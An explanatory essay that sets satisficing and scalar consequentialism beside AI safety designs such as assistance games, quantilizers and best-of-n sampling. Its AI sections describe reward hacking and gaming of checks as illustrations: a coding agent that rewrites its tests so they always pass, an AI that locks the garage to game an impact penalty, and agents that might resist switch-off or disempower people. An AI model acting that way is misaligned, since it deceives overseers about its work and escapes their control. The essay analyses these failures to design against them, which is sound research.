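Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, also wants a scalar view, but one in which rightness itself comes in degrees. In his main example, Betsy has promised to see a documentary at the cinema with her friend Daniel. She doesn't feel up to it, so she texts him and stays at home playing video games. This is wrong, but she could have burgled his house while he was out, or kept her promise and then bombed the cinema. The moral difference between keeping the promise and breaking it separates right from wrong, yet it is tiny compared with the difference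 between breaking it and killing everyone in the cinema.

Sinhababu thinks right acts differ in degree too. In his example, Toby gives 40 percent of his income to charity, which is right, but giving 50 percent would be more right. English has no word "righter", but Sinhababu's Croatian friends tell him their language has an equivalent, *ispravnije*.

Norcross starts from degrees of goodness and concludes that acts should also be judged by degrees, which invites the reply about the long jump. Sinhababu instead starts from the ordinary judgement that some acts are more wrong than others, and asks which moral theories can explain it. Consequentialists can explain this easily, because some acts have much worse results than others. Sinhababu thinks it is harder for a deontologist who says that an act is wrong because it is a theft. Stealing food from the starving is worse than stealing it from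 people who have plenty, but both acts are equally thefts.

Sinhababu explains the plain word "right" by comparing it with "tall". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town where no other building has more than three storeys, but not in midtown Manhattan. It is a fact that the building is tall in the town, but not a further fact beyond its height. Similarly, Toby's 40 percent is right compared with what most people give, but next to 50 percent, we may be somewhat tempted to say that only the larger gift is right. This is close to Norcross's contextualism, but Sinhababu leaves open which theory of language best explains the shift.

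Norcross and Sinhababu still disagree about whether rightness has a place in moral theory. Howard-Snyder and Norcross considered the idea that rightness and wrongness come in degrees, but concluded that a consequentialist cannot make sense of wrongness at all. Sinhababu holds that rightness is real and consists in having good enough consequences, just as water is real and consists of H₂O. Both sides accept the same ranking of acts, so much of their disagreement seems to be about words.

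Betsy's case is also less of a problem for satisficers than it may appear, because they can agree that some wrong acts are far worse than others. They can accept that "right" and "wrong" don't fully describe her options and still keep the distinction.

### A morality without demands

Critics raise the demandingness objection, that maximizing consequentialism demands too much, and scalar consequentialists reply that morality makes no demands. Giving all $30,000 would be much better than giving $15,000, but that does not mean the donor has to give it all.

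Norcross agrees with the critics that morality does not often require people to sacrifice their own interests for others. Strictly speaking, he has to reject their other claim, that people can go beyond the call of duty, because his view has no duties to exceed. He explains the appeal of the idea by saying that some acts are considerably better than we would expect from a reasonably decent person. The donor who gives everything has acted exceptionally in this sense.

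If the objection is that maximizers make false claims about what people have to do, it doesn't apply to scalar consequentialists, who make no such claims. Critics think this avoids the problem instead of solving it. McElwee finds the claim that nothing is obligatory at least as counterintuitive as the maximizer's extreme demands. *Degrees and demands*, a reply to Norcross's book, also argues that morality makes demands, although sometimes in degrees.

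Tobia thinks the answer deals with the objection quickly but not well, and he proposes a scalar view that does make demands. For each option except the best, it includes a demand not to choose that option when a better one is available. The donor who gives $15,000 obeys the demands not to give $3,000 and not to give nothing, but breaks the demand not to give $15,000 when $30,000 is possible. Tobia likes this result because the donor has partly met the demands of morality and deserves some praise and some blame. But the neighbour who gives nothing also breaks only one demand. Tobia would have to count a separate demand for each better option a person passes up, so that the neighbour breaks three and the donor one. He also concedes that obeying every demand would still be very taxing, since it means always doing what is best.

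Case argues that a moral theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things, regardless of how many requirements it contains. He imagines a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone agrees is useless, but that is not worth repealing. The law imposes requirements, but nobody needs to worry about them because they give people no serious reason to do anything.

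By this standard, scalar consequentialism may be just as demanding as maximizing. Norcross holds that the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid it as its wrongness would. He needs this claim to keep his view from being too lax about murder. But if dropping the word "wrong" doesn't weaken our reasons to avoid murder, it doesn't weaken our reasons to give to famine relief either. Case concludes that if people had decisive reason to give away all their disposable income before, they still have it.

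Norcross denies that a moral theory can settle how much weight a person should give to moral reasons compared with self-interest, so he could reply that the donor may have most moral reason to give everything without having most reason overall. But as Case points out, a maximizer can also say that moral reasons do not always outweigh other reasons. On the scalar view, the donor who stops at $15,000 does not act wrongly, but the case for giving the other $15,000 is no weaker.

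## The case for maximizing with a better objective

Satisficers and scalar consequentialists both give up the maximizing rule. A maximizer can reply that when maximizing leads to a bad result, the agent was probably maximizing the wrong thing, so the objective needs correcting rather than the rule.

### Pettit's reply to Slote

Philip Pettit gave the basic argument in his 1984 reply to Slote. Suppose an agent knows that option A is better than option B, but takes B because it is good enough. A is good enough too, so that gives the agent no reason to take B rather than A. Unless the agent has some further reason, Pettit considers the choice irrational and calls it "unmotivated submaximization," a phrase Chappell quotes. An agent who does have a further reason, such as a wish to keep life simple, may be maximizing after all, as Pettit thought the hero of the fairy tale might be.

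Satisficers can resist the charge of irrationality. Tenenbaum (2015) states their general rule this way. In any set of options, one marks the threshold, and you may choose any option at least as good as that one, even if a better one is available. He notes that advocates of satisficing generally claim only that such a choice is not irrational. They don't need a reason to prefer the worse option if, as Tucker argues, an option's being better justifies choosing it without requiring that choice.

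*The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* instead disputes that anyone with a further reason is really maximizing. It argues that some reasons do not involve maximizing any kind of value, even value relative to the agent. For example, a woman may keep a promise because she made it, not because she ranks outcomes with kept promises higher. But consequentialists explain moral reasons by the value of outcomes, so this defence is of little use to a satisficing consequentialist.

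### A threshold that maximizes

Like the house seller who weighed the cost of another week on the market, a maximizer may stop searching early. The stopping point can even be a fixed threshold. Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each flat is worth between 0 and 100 to them, with every value equally likely, and each viewing costs 2 in time and effort. They have found a flat worth *r* and can either take it or view another. The next flat will be better with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and if it is, the average improvement will be (100 − *r*)/2. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore

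(100 − *r*)/100 × (100 − *r*)/2 = (100 − *r*)² / 200

Another viewing is worthwhile as long as this is more than 2. The two are equal when (100 − *r*)² = 400, which gives *r* = 80, so the best policy is to take the first flat worth at least 80.

| Lowest value accepted | Average number of viewings | Average value of the flat taken | Average cost of viewings | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
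| 0 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

Someone who holds out for a flat worth 99 gets a better flat but a far worse result overall. A maximizer who understands this will behave like a satisficer with a threshold of 80. You could tell them apart by changing the cost of a viewing. The maximizer would raise the threshold to 90 if the cost fell to 0.5, and lower it to 60 if the cost rose to 8. A satisficer who wants a flat worth 80 would keep the same threshold. And if both could choose between flats worth 85 and 95 at no extra cost, only the maximizer would have to take the better one.

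All of this assumes that the flat-hunter knows how the values are distributed, which Simon thought people generally don't.

### Giving extra weight to the agent's own interests

A maximizer can answer the demandingness objection by giving the agent's own losses more weight in the ranking. In the donation example, suppose each life saved counts for 100 units and the donor's loss grows steeply as their savings run out. The losses below and the weight of 20 are illustrative.

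| Gift | Benefit to others | Cost to the donor | Net benefit | Net benefit with the donor's cost counted 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3,000 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 80 |
| $15,000 | 500 | 10 | 490 | 300 |
| $30,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 200 |

With the extra weight, the best option is to give $15,000. This makes morality less demanding, but under strict maximization, giving the full $30,000 is now wrong because it scores only 200.

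Samuel Scheffler avoided this result in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) by making the extra weight optional. His agent-centred prerogative allows people to decline a better act if the loss to others is no more than some multiple of what they would sacrifice by doing it. With a multiple of 20, the donor may stop at $15,000 because others lose 500 units and the donor saves 30, which count as 600. The donor may not stop at $3,000, because compared with giving $15,000, others would lose 400 units and the donor would save only 9, which count as 180. Giving $30,000 is still permissible and best. The prerogative does not cover declining an improvement that requires no sacrifice from the agent, because any multiple of zero is zero.

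Strictly speaking, this is no longer a maximizing view, because the donor may choose the lesser of two permissible gifts. Chappell describes a related idea from Lawlor and Portmore, in which people's own interests get disproportionate weight and they must help others only when their moral reasons still outweigh those interests.

A theory that gives the agent's interests extra weight can permit killing for personal gain unless it also includes a rule against harming people. Consequentialists attach no basic importance to the difference between killing and letting die. If the donor may keep $15,000 that would have saved five people, then by the same calculation he may kill five people to gain $15,000. A maximizer who counts everyone equally can reject this, because killing five people for money does not lead to the best outcome.

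### Several meanings of "ought"

Chappell can combine a maximizing account of reasons with a satisficing account of obligation because he distinguishes several senses of "ought". In one sense, people ought to do whatever they have most reason to do. In another, which he calls obligation, they ought to meet a standard of minimal decency and deserve blame if they fall below it. He also accepts the scalar view of the strength of reasons.

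These claims would conflict if there were a single, basic property of wrongness. Derek Parfit held that one sense of "wrong", which he expressed as "mustn't-be-done", could not be defined. Chappell thinks consequentialists should reject such a property because they have no principled way to say where wrongness begins on a continuous scale of outcomes. But if "wrong" means "blameworthy", they can use a theory of blame to draw the line.

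Chappell thinks it is useful to have both a standard for what people have most reason to do and a lower standard of minimal decency. People can aspire to the higher standard and use the lower one to decide when to hold others to account. The lower one can also serve as a backup for people who know they will often fall short of the best. He says no authoritative rule settles how high to aim between the two.

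Chappell encourages consequentialists to make the bolder claim that people have most reason overall, and not only most moral reason, to do what is best. If that is right, the donor who stops at $15,000 escapes blame but still fails to do what they have most reason to do. Case defines demandingness in terms of what people have most reason to do, so by that definition the theory is no less demanding than before.

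### Maximizing when the objective is uncertain

In AI, a designer can keep the maximizing rule and make the agent uncertain about its objective. Instead of a single proxy, the agent has a set of possible objectives θ, each with a probability. It chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(θ) × V(*a*; θ)

where V(*a*; θ) is the expected value of the act if θ is the true objective. This does not make the agent safer by itself. If the agent cannot learn anything more about θ, the weighted sum is just another fixed objective, which it may pursue to the same extremes. Uncertainty helps if the agent can learn more before it acts, or if its designers also make it avoid risks.

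Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined uncertainty with risk avoidance in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers choose a reward with a particular training environment in mind, so it is weak evidence about anything that environment lacked. In one example, a robot trained on grass and dirt later encounters lava. Many possible rewards would have worked equally well in training, and some of them heavily penalize lava, so the robot plans for the worse possibilities and goes around it. This risk avoidance is an addition to maximizing expected value.

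In an assistance game, a human and a machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the machine has to learn this from what she does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains how this can give the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the human's decision to use it is evidence about what she wants.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the human wants it and −10 if she does not, while shutting down is worth 0. The machine estimates a 60% chance that she wants it. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine waits for the human, who will allow the plan if she wants it and switch the machine off if she does not, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so a maximizer waits.

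Humans can also make mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a human who decides whether to use the switch according to a noisy version of her true utility. In the simpler example, let *p* be the machine's probability that the plan is good, and let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. Then

value of acting immediately = 10(2*p* − 1)

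value of waiting = 10(*p* − *e*)

When the machine favours the plan, waiting is better only if the human's error rate, *e*, is less than 1 − *p*, the probability the machine assigns to being wrong itself. At 60% confidence, the machine waits if the human errs less than 40% of the time. At 95%, it waits only if she errs less than 5% of the time. The protection therefore weakens as the machine becomes more confident, even if that confidence is mistaken.

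### When the uncertainty is badly specified

A machine can also misinterpret what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. The human wants A, and the robot initially assigns A probability *b*.

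The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were building alone. If she wanted A, she would certainly place the block at the side, and if she wanted B, she would do so half the time. After she places it there, the robot's probability for A becomes

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* starts at 25%, it rises only to 40%, so the robot still favours B and puts the next block on top. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have put the next one at the side. Both sequences produce shape B. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below one-third for A, the human cannot prevent it from building the wrong shape.

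Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the human chooses her moves partly to communicate. The robot can then infer from a block at the side that she wants A. They prove that, for a special class of assistance games, one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal strategy, and the human can convey any goal the robot considers possible, whatever the robot's initial probabilities. Earlier researchers worried that such robots would depend too much on humans behaving like teachers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robots respond more to human cues even if that assumption is inaccurate. They tested the method on the block-building task, which is far simpler than most real work.

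Changing how the robot interprets the human cannot help if the true objective is missing from the robot's list of candidates, because under Bayes' rule an objective that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the human does. Designers might avoid this problem by revising the objective while the agent is in use. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could give feedback on the agent's actions, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about the designer's wishes from its surroundings. Their theorem about catastrophe covers only objectives fixed in advance, and they leave open when continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

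Learning to assist people well is also computationally hard. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions each for the human and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning methods for repeated games that come with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Earlier researchers, including a group in 2025, designed methods that worked well in experiments but had no such guarantee.

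This guarantee does not settle the safety question. It requires the human to follow a learning algorithm too, and her preferences may change between rounds but not in response to what the assistant did. The assistant must also see the true reward after every round, which a designer with only a proxy cannot provide.

### Values that do not form a single ranking

All of these methods assume there is a true objective to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable. If Berlin is right, no single utility function captures what a person wants, and a machine that is uncertain which function is correct would still be wrong to assume that one of them must be.

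In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that high-stakes systems should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty. He starts from proofs that some plausible principles about the welfare of populations cannot all be true. For example, four principles might imply that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four. Learning from people does not remove the conflict, because their judgements contain it too.

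One of Eckersley's solutions is to leave some comparisons open. At least two of the four must be open, because settling any three would settle the fourth. His other solution is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 25% or more.

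Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could be large, since someone who can switch an agent off may threaten nearly any objective it might have.

An agent whose comparisons are uncertain still needs a rule for choosing an action. Eckersley suggests it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Alternatively, it could choose at random among actions sufficiently likely to be best, but then it would no longer be maximizing.

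## The case for mild optimization and quantilizers in AI

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. For example, an agent might pick at random among good options instead of maximizing, which some AI researchers think makes it safer. If nobody can write an objective without errors, designers can at least limit how hard the agent searches for whatever scores highest.

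### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains mild optimization with an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. It doesn't go on to fill the galaxy with pink cars or keep working on the first one for tiny improvements in its score.

Giving the AI a small task is not enough to make it behave this way. An AI told to paint one car could still use enormous resources to become slightly more certain of success, because the task limits what the AI is trying to achieve but not how hard it tries.

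Designers could also penalize the AI for its side effects. But a maximizer would then try to minimize its measured impact, so it would exploit a flaw in the penalty just as it would exploit a flaw in the goal. If the penalty counts everything in the garage that has moved by evening, the AI might lock the doors so that the owner can't drive the car away.

Yudkowsky thinks the three approaches work best together. A mild optimizer is less likely to exploit flaws in the goal or the penalty, but it could still choose an easy method with terrible side effects. The penalty would discourage it from using such methods.

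The pink car example shows what designers want, but not how to get it. They could tell the AI to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 95 out of 100, as a satisficer would. But this rule would allow a mild plan without requiring one, since an extreme plan that scores 99.9999 would be just as acceptable as an ordinary plan that scores 96.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact rule in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

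1. Start with a base distribution D, which gives each available action a probability. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the proxy objective, U.
3. Keep the top fraction q. This means the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the probability in D, however many actions that is.
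4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in D.

The table below gives invented figures for the coding agent that could rewrite its own tests. D describes what human programmers do when some of a program's 100 tests fail, and U is the number of tests that pass afterwards.

| Plan | Probability in D | Tests passed | Maximizer | Quantilizer, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the tests so that they always pass | 0.1% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
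| Find and fix the underlying fault | 4.9% | 98 | 0% | 49% |
| Fix most of the bugs separately | 15% | 90 | 0% | 50% |
| Fix one bug | 50% | 75 | 0% | 0% |
| Leave the program alone | 30% | 70 | 0% | 0% |

The first two plans make up 5% of D, so the quantilizer needs another 5% to reach 10%. It takes this from the third plan and ignores the rest. Dividing each included share by 10% gives the probabilities in the last column. The quantilizer does much better than a typical programmer and cheats 1% of the time, while the maximizer always cheats.

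The parameter q controls how mild the agent is. When q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution D. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximizer, except that it never takes an action with zero probability in D. In this example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% would cheat every time.

MIRI describes quantilization as a way to formalize satisficing, but a quantilizer differs from the satisficers that philosophers discuss. Its threshold depends on how well the base distribution usually does, whereas the two standards Hurka distinguished are a fixed level of goodness and a fixed distance from the best option. A satisficer can also choose any option above the threshold, including the most extreme one, while a quantilizer has to choose among them at random, which makes it possible to limit the danger.

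### The bound on hidden costs

Let Q(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. For every action,

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / q

A quantilizer takes an action above the cut-off with probability D(*a*)/q and never takes one below it. An action that straddles the cut-off, like the third plan in the table, gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(*a*)/q. A quantilizer with q = 10% is therefore at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to take any particular action.

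This also limits the harm that the proxy leaves out. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, and suppose that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

E_Q[*c*] = Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (D(*a*)/q) × *c*(*a*) = E_D[*c*] / q

where E_D[*c*] is the average hidden cost of actions drawn from the base distribution.

Suppose one base action in a million is disastrous. Let *c* be 1 for a disastrous action and 0 for any other, so the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If q = 0.01, that probability is at most 100 times one in a million, or one in ten thousand. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%, and it is zero if none are. A maximizer has no such limit, because a single disastrous action makes disaster certain if it has the highest score.

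Designers can use this bound without knowing which actions are disastrous, as long as they know that such actions are rare in the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even if you can't vouch for any particular apple.

But the limit applies to each decision separately. An agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Someone drawing 10,000 actions from the base distribution would have a 1% chance.

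### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

The bound alone doesn't show that quantilizing is the best way to be cautious. To argue that it is, Taylor imagines an adversary who sees the agent's strategy and then decides which actions have hidden costs. The adversary can make any action as costly as it likes, provided that the average hidden cost over the base distribution is at most *k*.

The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the base distribution D. Suppose the average cost under D can be at most *k* = $1, and a maximizer always takes an action that has a one-in-a-million probability in D. The adversary can give that action a hidden cost of $1,000,000, because this adds only $1 to the average under D. The maximizer then loses the full $1,000,000. Against a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the adversary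 can cause an expected loss of at most $100.

In general, an agent can guarantee an expected hidden cost of no more than *k*/q only if it never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in D. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within that limit by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the limit allows, then doing the same for each next action until the probabilities add up to 100%.

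Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that systems lack this protection when they maximize a weighted sum of their proxy score and their similarity to human demonstrations, as many do. The similarity term discourages unusual actions, but the agent may still settle on a single action, and that action could carry all the hidden cost. If the range of actions is continuous, each action has probability zero in D, so the possible loss has no limit.

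We can also use this argument to choose *q*. The true value that a quantilizer can guarantee is its average proxy score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose the scores of base actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and *k* is 0.5.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
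| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best choice is q = 0.1. Reducing it further adds less than five points to the proxy score but raises the possible harm from 5 to 500. A designer who chooses q this way is still maximizing the worst-case result, but the agent itself does not maximize the proxy.

In practice, the designer doesn't know *k*. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate it, or decide how much risk is acceptable. They worry that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A designer who could see only the second column of the table would have no reason to stop at 0.1.

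### Hidden benefits

In Taylor's argument, actions can be worse than the proxy indicates, but not better. Ordinary human actions might have both large hidden benefits and large hidden harms, which cancel out on average. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, so imitating humans looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only from that half and lose 1,000 every time.

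The bound still holds, because the costs alone average 500 across the base distribution, and 500 divided by 0.5 is 1,000. But designers can't judge how safe the base distribution is from how well things usually turn out. They have to count the harms without subtracting the benefits.

Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions, all of which require the hidden value of the demonstrations to average at least −*k*.

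| Possible hidden effects | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits limited, costs unlimited | Quantilizing |
| Costs limited, benefits unlimited | Maximizing or imitating |
| Both unlimited | Imitating |

If the hidden harm from any action is at most 10 points, for example, a maximizer can guarantee a result no worse than its top proxy score minus 10. Quantilizing would lower the proxy score without lowering the limit on harm. The case for quantilizers is therefore strongest when the proxy leaves out possible catastrophes but no comparably large benefits. That may be true of a narrow task such as maintaining software, but it is less plausible for an AI whose decisions affect the whole economy.

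### Finding a safe base distribution

MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends heavily on its base distribution. If one in a hundred actions drawn from that distribution is disastrous, the upper bound on the probability of disaster at q = 0.01 is 100%, which is uninformative. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy distribution would come from.

The usual suggestion for a quantilizer's base distribution is human behaviour. MIRI gives the example of an AI asked to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease. This might score well on a badly written objective, but a human researcher would almost never do it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

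However, designers can't directly observe the probability of everything a human might do. Carey notes that in practice a quantilizer has only a sample of demonstrations, and it learns to imitate the best of them imperfectly. The bound for an ideal quantilizer doesn't apply to this approximation. A few thousand demonstrations also can't establish that disastrous actions are as rare as one in a million. People might have avoided such actions for reasons the imitator didn't learn, or because no situation made them tempting.

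Even a perfectly safe base distribution limits what a quantilizer can achieve. The bound applies to good actions as well as bad ones, so if a human would succeed at a task with probability *p*, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most *p*/*q*. Suppose a researcher has a one in a billion chance of proposing a drug that cures a disease. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten million. To make success likely, *q* would have to be around one in a billion, and the quantilizer could then be a billion times as likely as the researcher to do something disastrous.

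This is a serious limitation, because people want advanced AI largely for things that humans can't do. Quantilizers are more promising for tasks that humans sometimes do well and want done well more often. Taylor also suggested "targeted-impact" quantilization, which keeps the agent's impact low in one domain without requiring low impact everywhere. This might provide more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

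### Many choices in a row

So far, the quantilizer has made one choice at a time. Suppose it makes T choices in a row and quantilizes each of them separately. Each action may be 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so a particular sequence of actions may be

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = (1/q)^T

times as likely. With q = 0.01 and three steps, this is a factor of a million. If a disaster requires three actions in a row, each with a 1% chance in the base distribution, a human would cause it one time in a million, but the quantilizer could cause it every time. Each of its actions would be one that humans take fairly often.

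If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step, the original bound still holds. The expected harm from each step is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, so the same is true of the total. The bound can fail when actions that are harmless separately cause harm in combination.

Taylor illustrates this with an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50%. Another computer happens to record every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the record is the code for a dangerous AI, the computer will start it. With q = 0.5, each trade is at most twice as likely as in the base distribution, but the whole sequence could be 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Taylor uses the example to show that designers can't assume the harms from separate choices simply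 add up, though she doesn't suggest that quantilizing each choice separately would usually lead to anything like this.

A safer method is to quantilize once, over complete plans. Carey's definition allows this by treating an agent's whole policy as a single action. The bound is then 1/q however many steps the plan has, but the agent gains much less from quantilizing. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a human gets each one right 90% of the time. The human completes the whole task correctly about 0.0027% of the time (0.9^100). Quantilizing over complete plans with q = 0.01 raises this to at most 0.27%. Quantilizing each step separately could raise it to 100%, but without any useful limit on harmful combinations. For long tasks, a designer has to give up much of either the safety or the improvement, unless there is reason to think the harms from different steps are separate.

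### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language model developers already use a method with the same kind of bound, though usually to get better answers, not to guarantee safety. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a second system scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The model's usual outputs are the base distribution, and the score is the proxy objective.

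An answer can win only if the model has written it at least once. If the model writes a certain answer with probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *n* × *p*

so best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most *n* times as likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers have the same score. If F is the probability that a single answer scores no higher than this one, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores lower, this answer wins with probability F^*n* − (F⁻)^*n*.

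Best-of-*n* sampling therefore has the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/*n*, and the two are closely related in practice. A developer could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by sampling 1,000 answers and choosing one of the best ten at random. Best-of-100 sampling instead takes the single best of 100 answers.

The two methods still favour different answers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses from the top 1% of the base distribution D, in proportion to each answer's probability in D. The best of 100 samples comes from the top 1% only about 63% of the time. If answers have a continuous range of scores, taking the best of *n* samples multiplies the probability of an answer that beats a fraction *u* of the model's outputs by *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1), a form that appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). This multiplier rises smoothly towards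 *n* as *u* approaches 1. An extremely rare disastrous answer with the highest possible score is about equally likely under either method.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) explains that averaging the true quality of answers with these weights gives the expected quality of the winner. Suppose true quality rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the score increases, except that the top 0.1% of answers are worthless and score highly only because of the scorer's errors. The winner's expected quality is about 50 with one sample, 90 with ten and 94 with 30, but falls to 89 with 100 and 37 with 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. Depending on where the scorer's errors are, quality can instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall before it rises.

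*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n sampling is open to reward hacking when the scorer is accurate only on typical outputs. Quantilizers are designed under the same assumption. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make a similar assumption and judge a method by how often people would prefer its answers to the model's usual ones. They prove that best-of-n sampling is optimal by this measure if *n* is well chosen, but that reward hacking can occur when *n* is large. They also propose a variant that limits how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual outputs, and prove that its performance does not get worse as *n* grows.

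Developers who rely on the bound have to keep *n* fixed. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n sampling can return only what the base model can produce, but that more samples make it easier to find rare answers that exploit the scorer. An agent that uses best-of-n sampling at every step of a long task also has the problem of repeated choices, and its bound over *T* steps is *n*^T.

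A language model may be a worse base distribution than a careful human, because its training could already have made some kinds of cheating common. If a coding model rewrites the tests in 5% of its attempts and those attempts score highest, the top-scoring attempt out of 20 will be one that rewrote the tests 64% of the time.

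## The case for agents that aim at a target range

Quantilizers and best-of-*n* sampling limit how strongly an agent favours high scores, but a higher score still counts as better. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), wants to drop that assumption. His SatisfIA project designs agents that try to bring a measured quantity into a target range, which the group calls an aspiration. In the main example from PIK's *The SatisfIA project*, a powerful AI has to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

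### A range instead of a floor

Simon's aspiration levels were minimums, since his house seller would always have been happy with a higher price. A target range also has an upper limit. For example, a household might want about six apples and send a robot to get them.

| Plan | Average number of apples | Floor: at least 6 | Range: 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy six | 6 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Empty the shop | 300 | Accepted | Rejected |
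| Flip a coin between buying none and buying twelve | 6 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Steal six | 6 | Accepted | Accepted |

A floor never rules out maximizing, because a plan that gets as many apples as possible meets any floor that can be met. A target range does rule it out, although it still allows the coin flip and the theft.

PIK objects that a satisficer still has an objective on which more is better and just stops partway, which leaves it exposed to Goodhart's law. A designer might not want such an objective at all. With temperature, for example, nobody wants as much warming as possible or as little as possible. But the GDP half of the climate instruction sets only a minimum, so an AI could satisfy it by pushing GDP as high as possible. A range gives protection only if its upper end is below what the agent could achieve. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations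 in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats the satisficer as a special case, an agent whose range extends to the maximum.

Slote's moderate person is free to turn down a second helping, but an agent with a target range may have to. If the robot has bought six apples and a shopkeeper offers it six more for free, accepting them would put its total outside the range. Heitzig's group replies that the metric only describes the world and doesn't measure how good the world is. That reply is reasonable for temperature or apples, but not for a metric such as lives saved, where refusing to save more would be gratuitous suboptimality.

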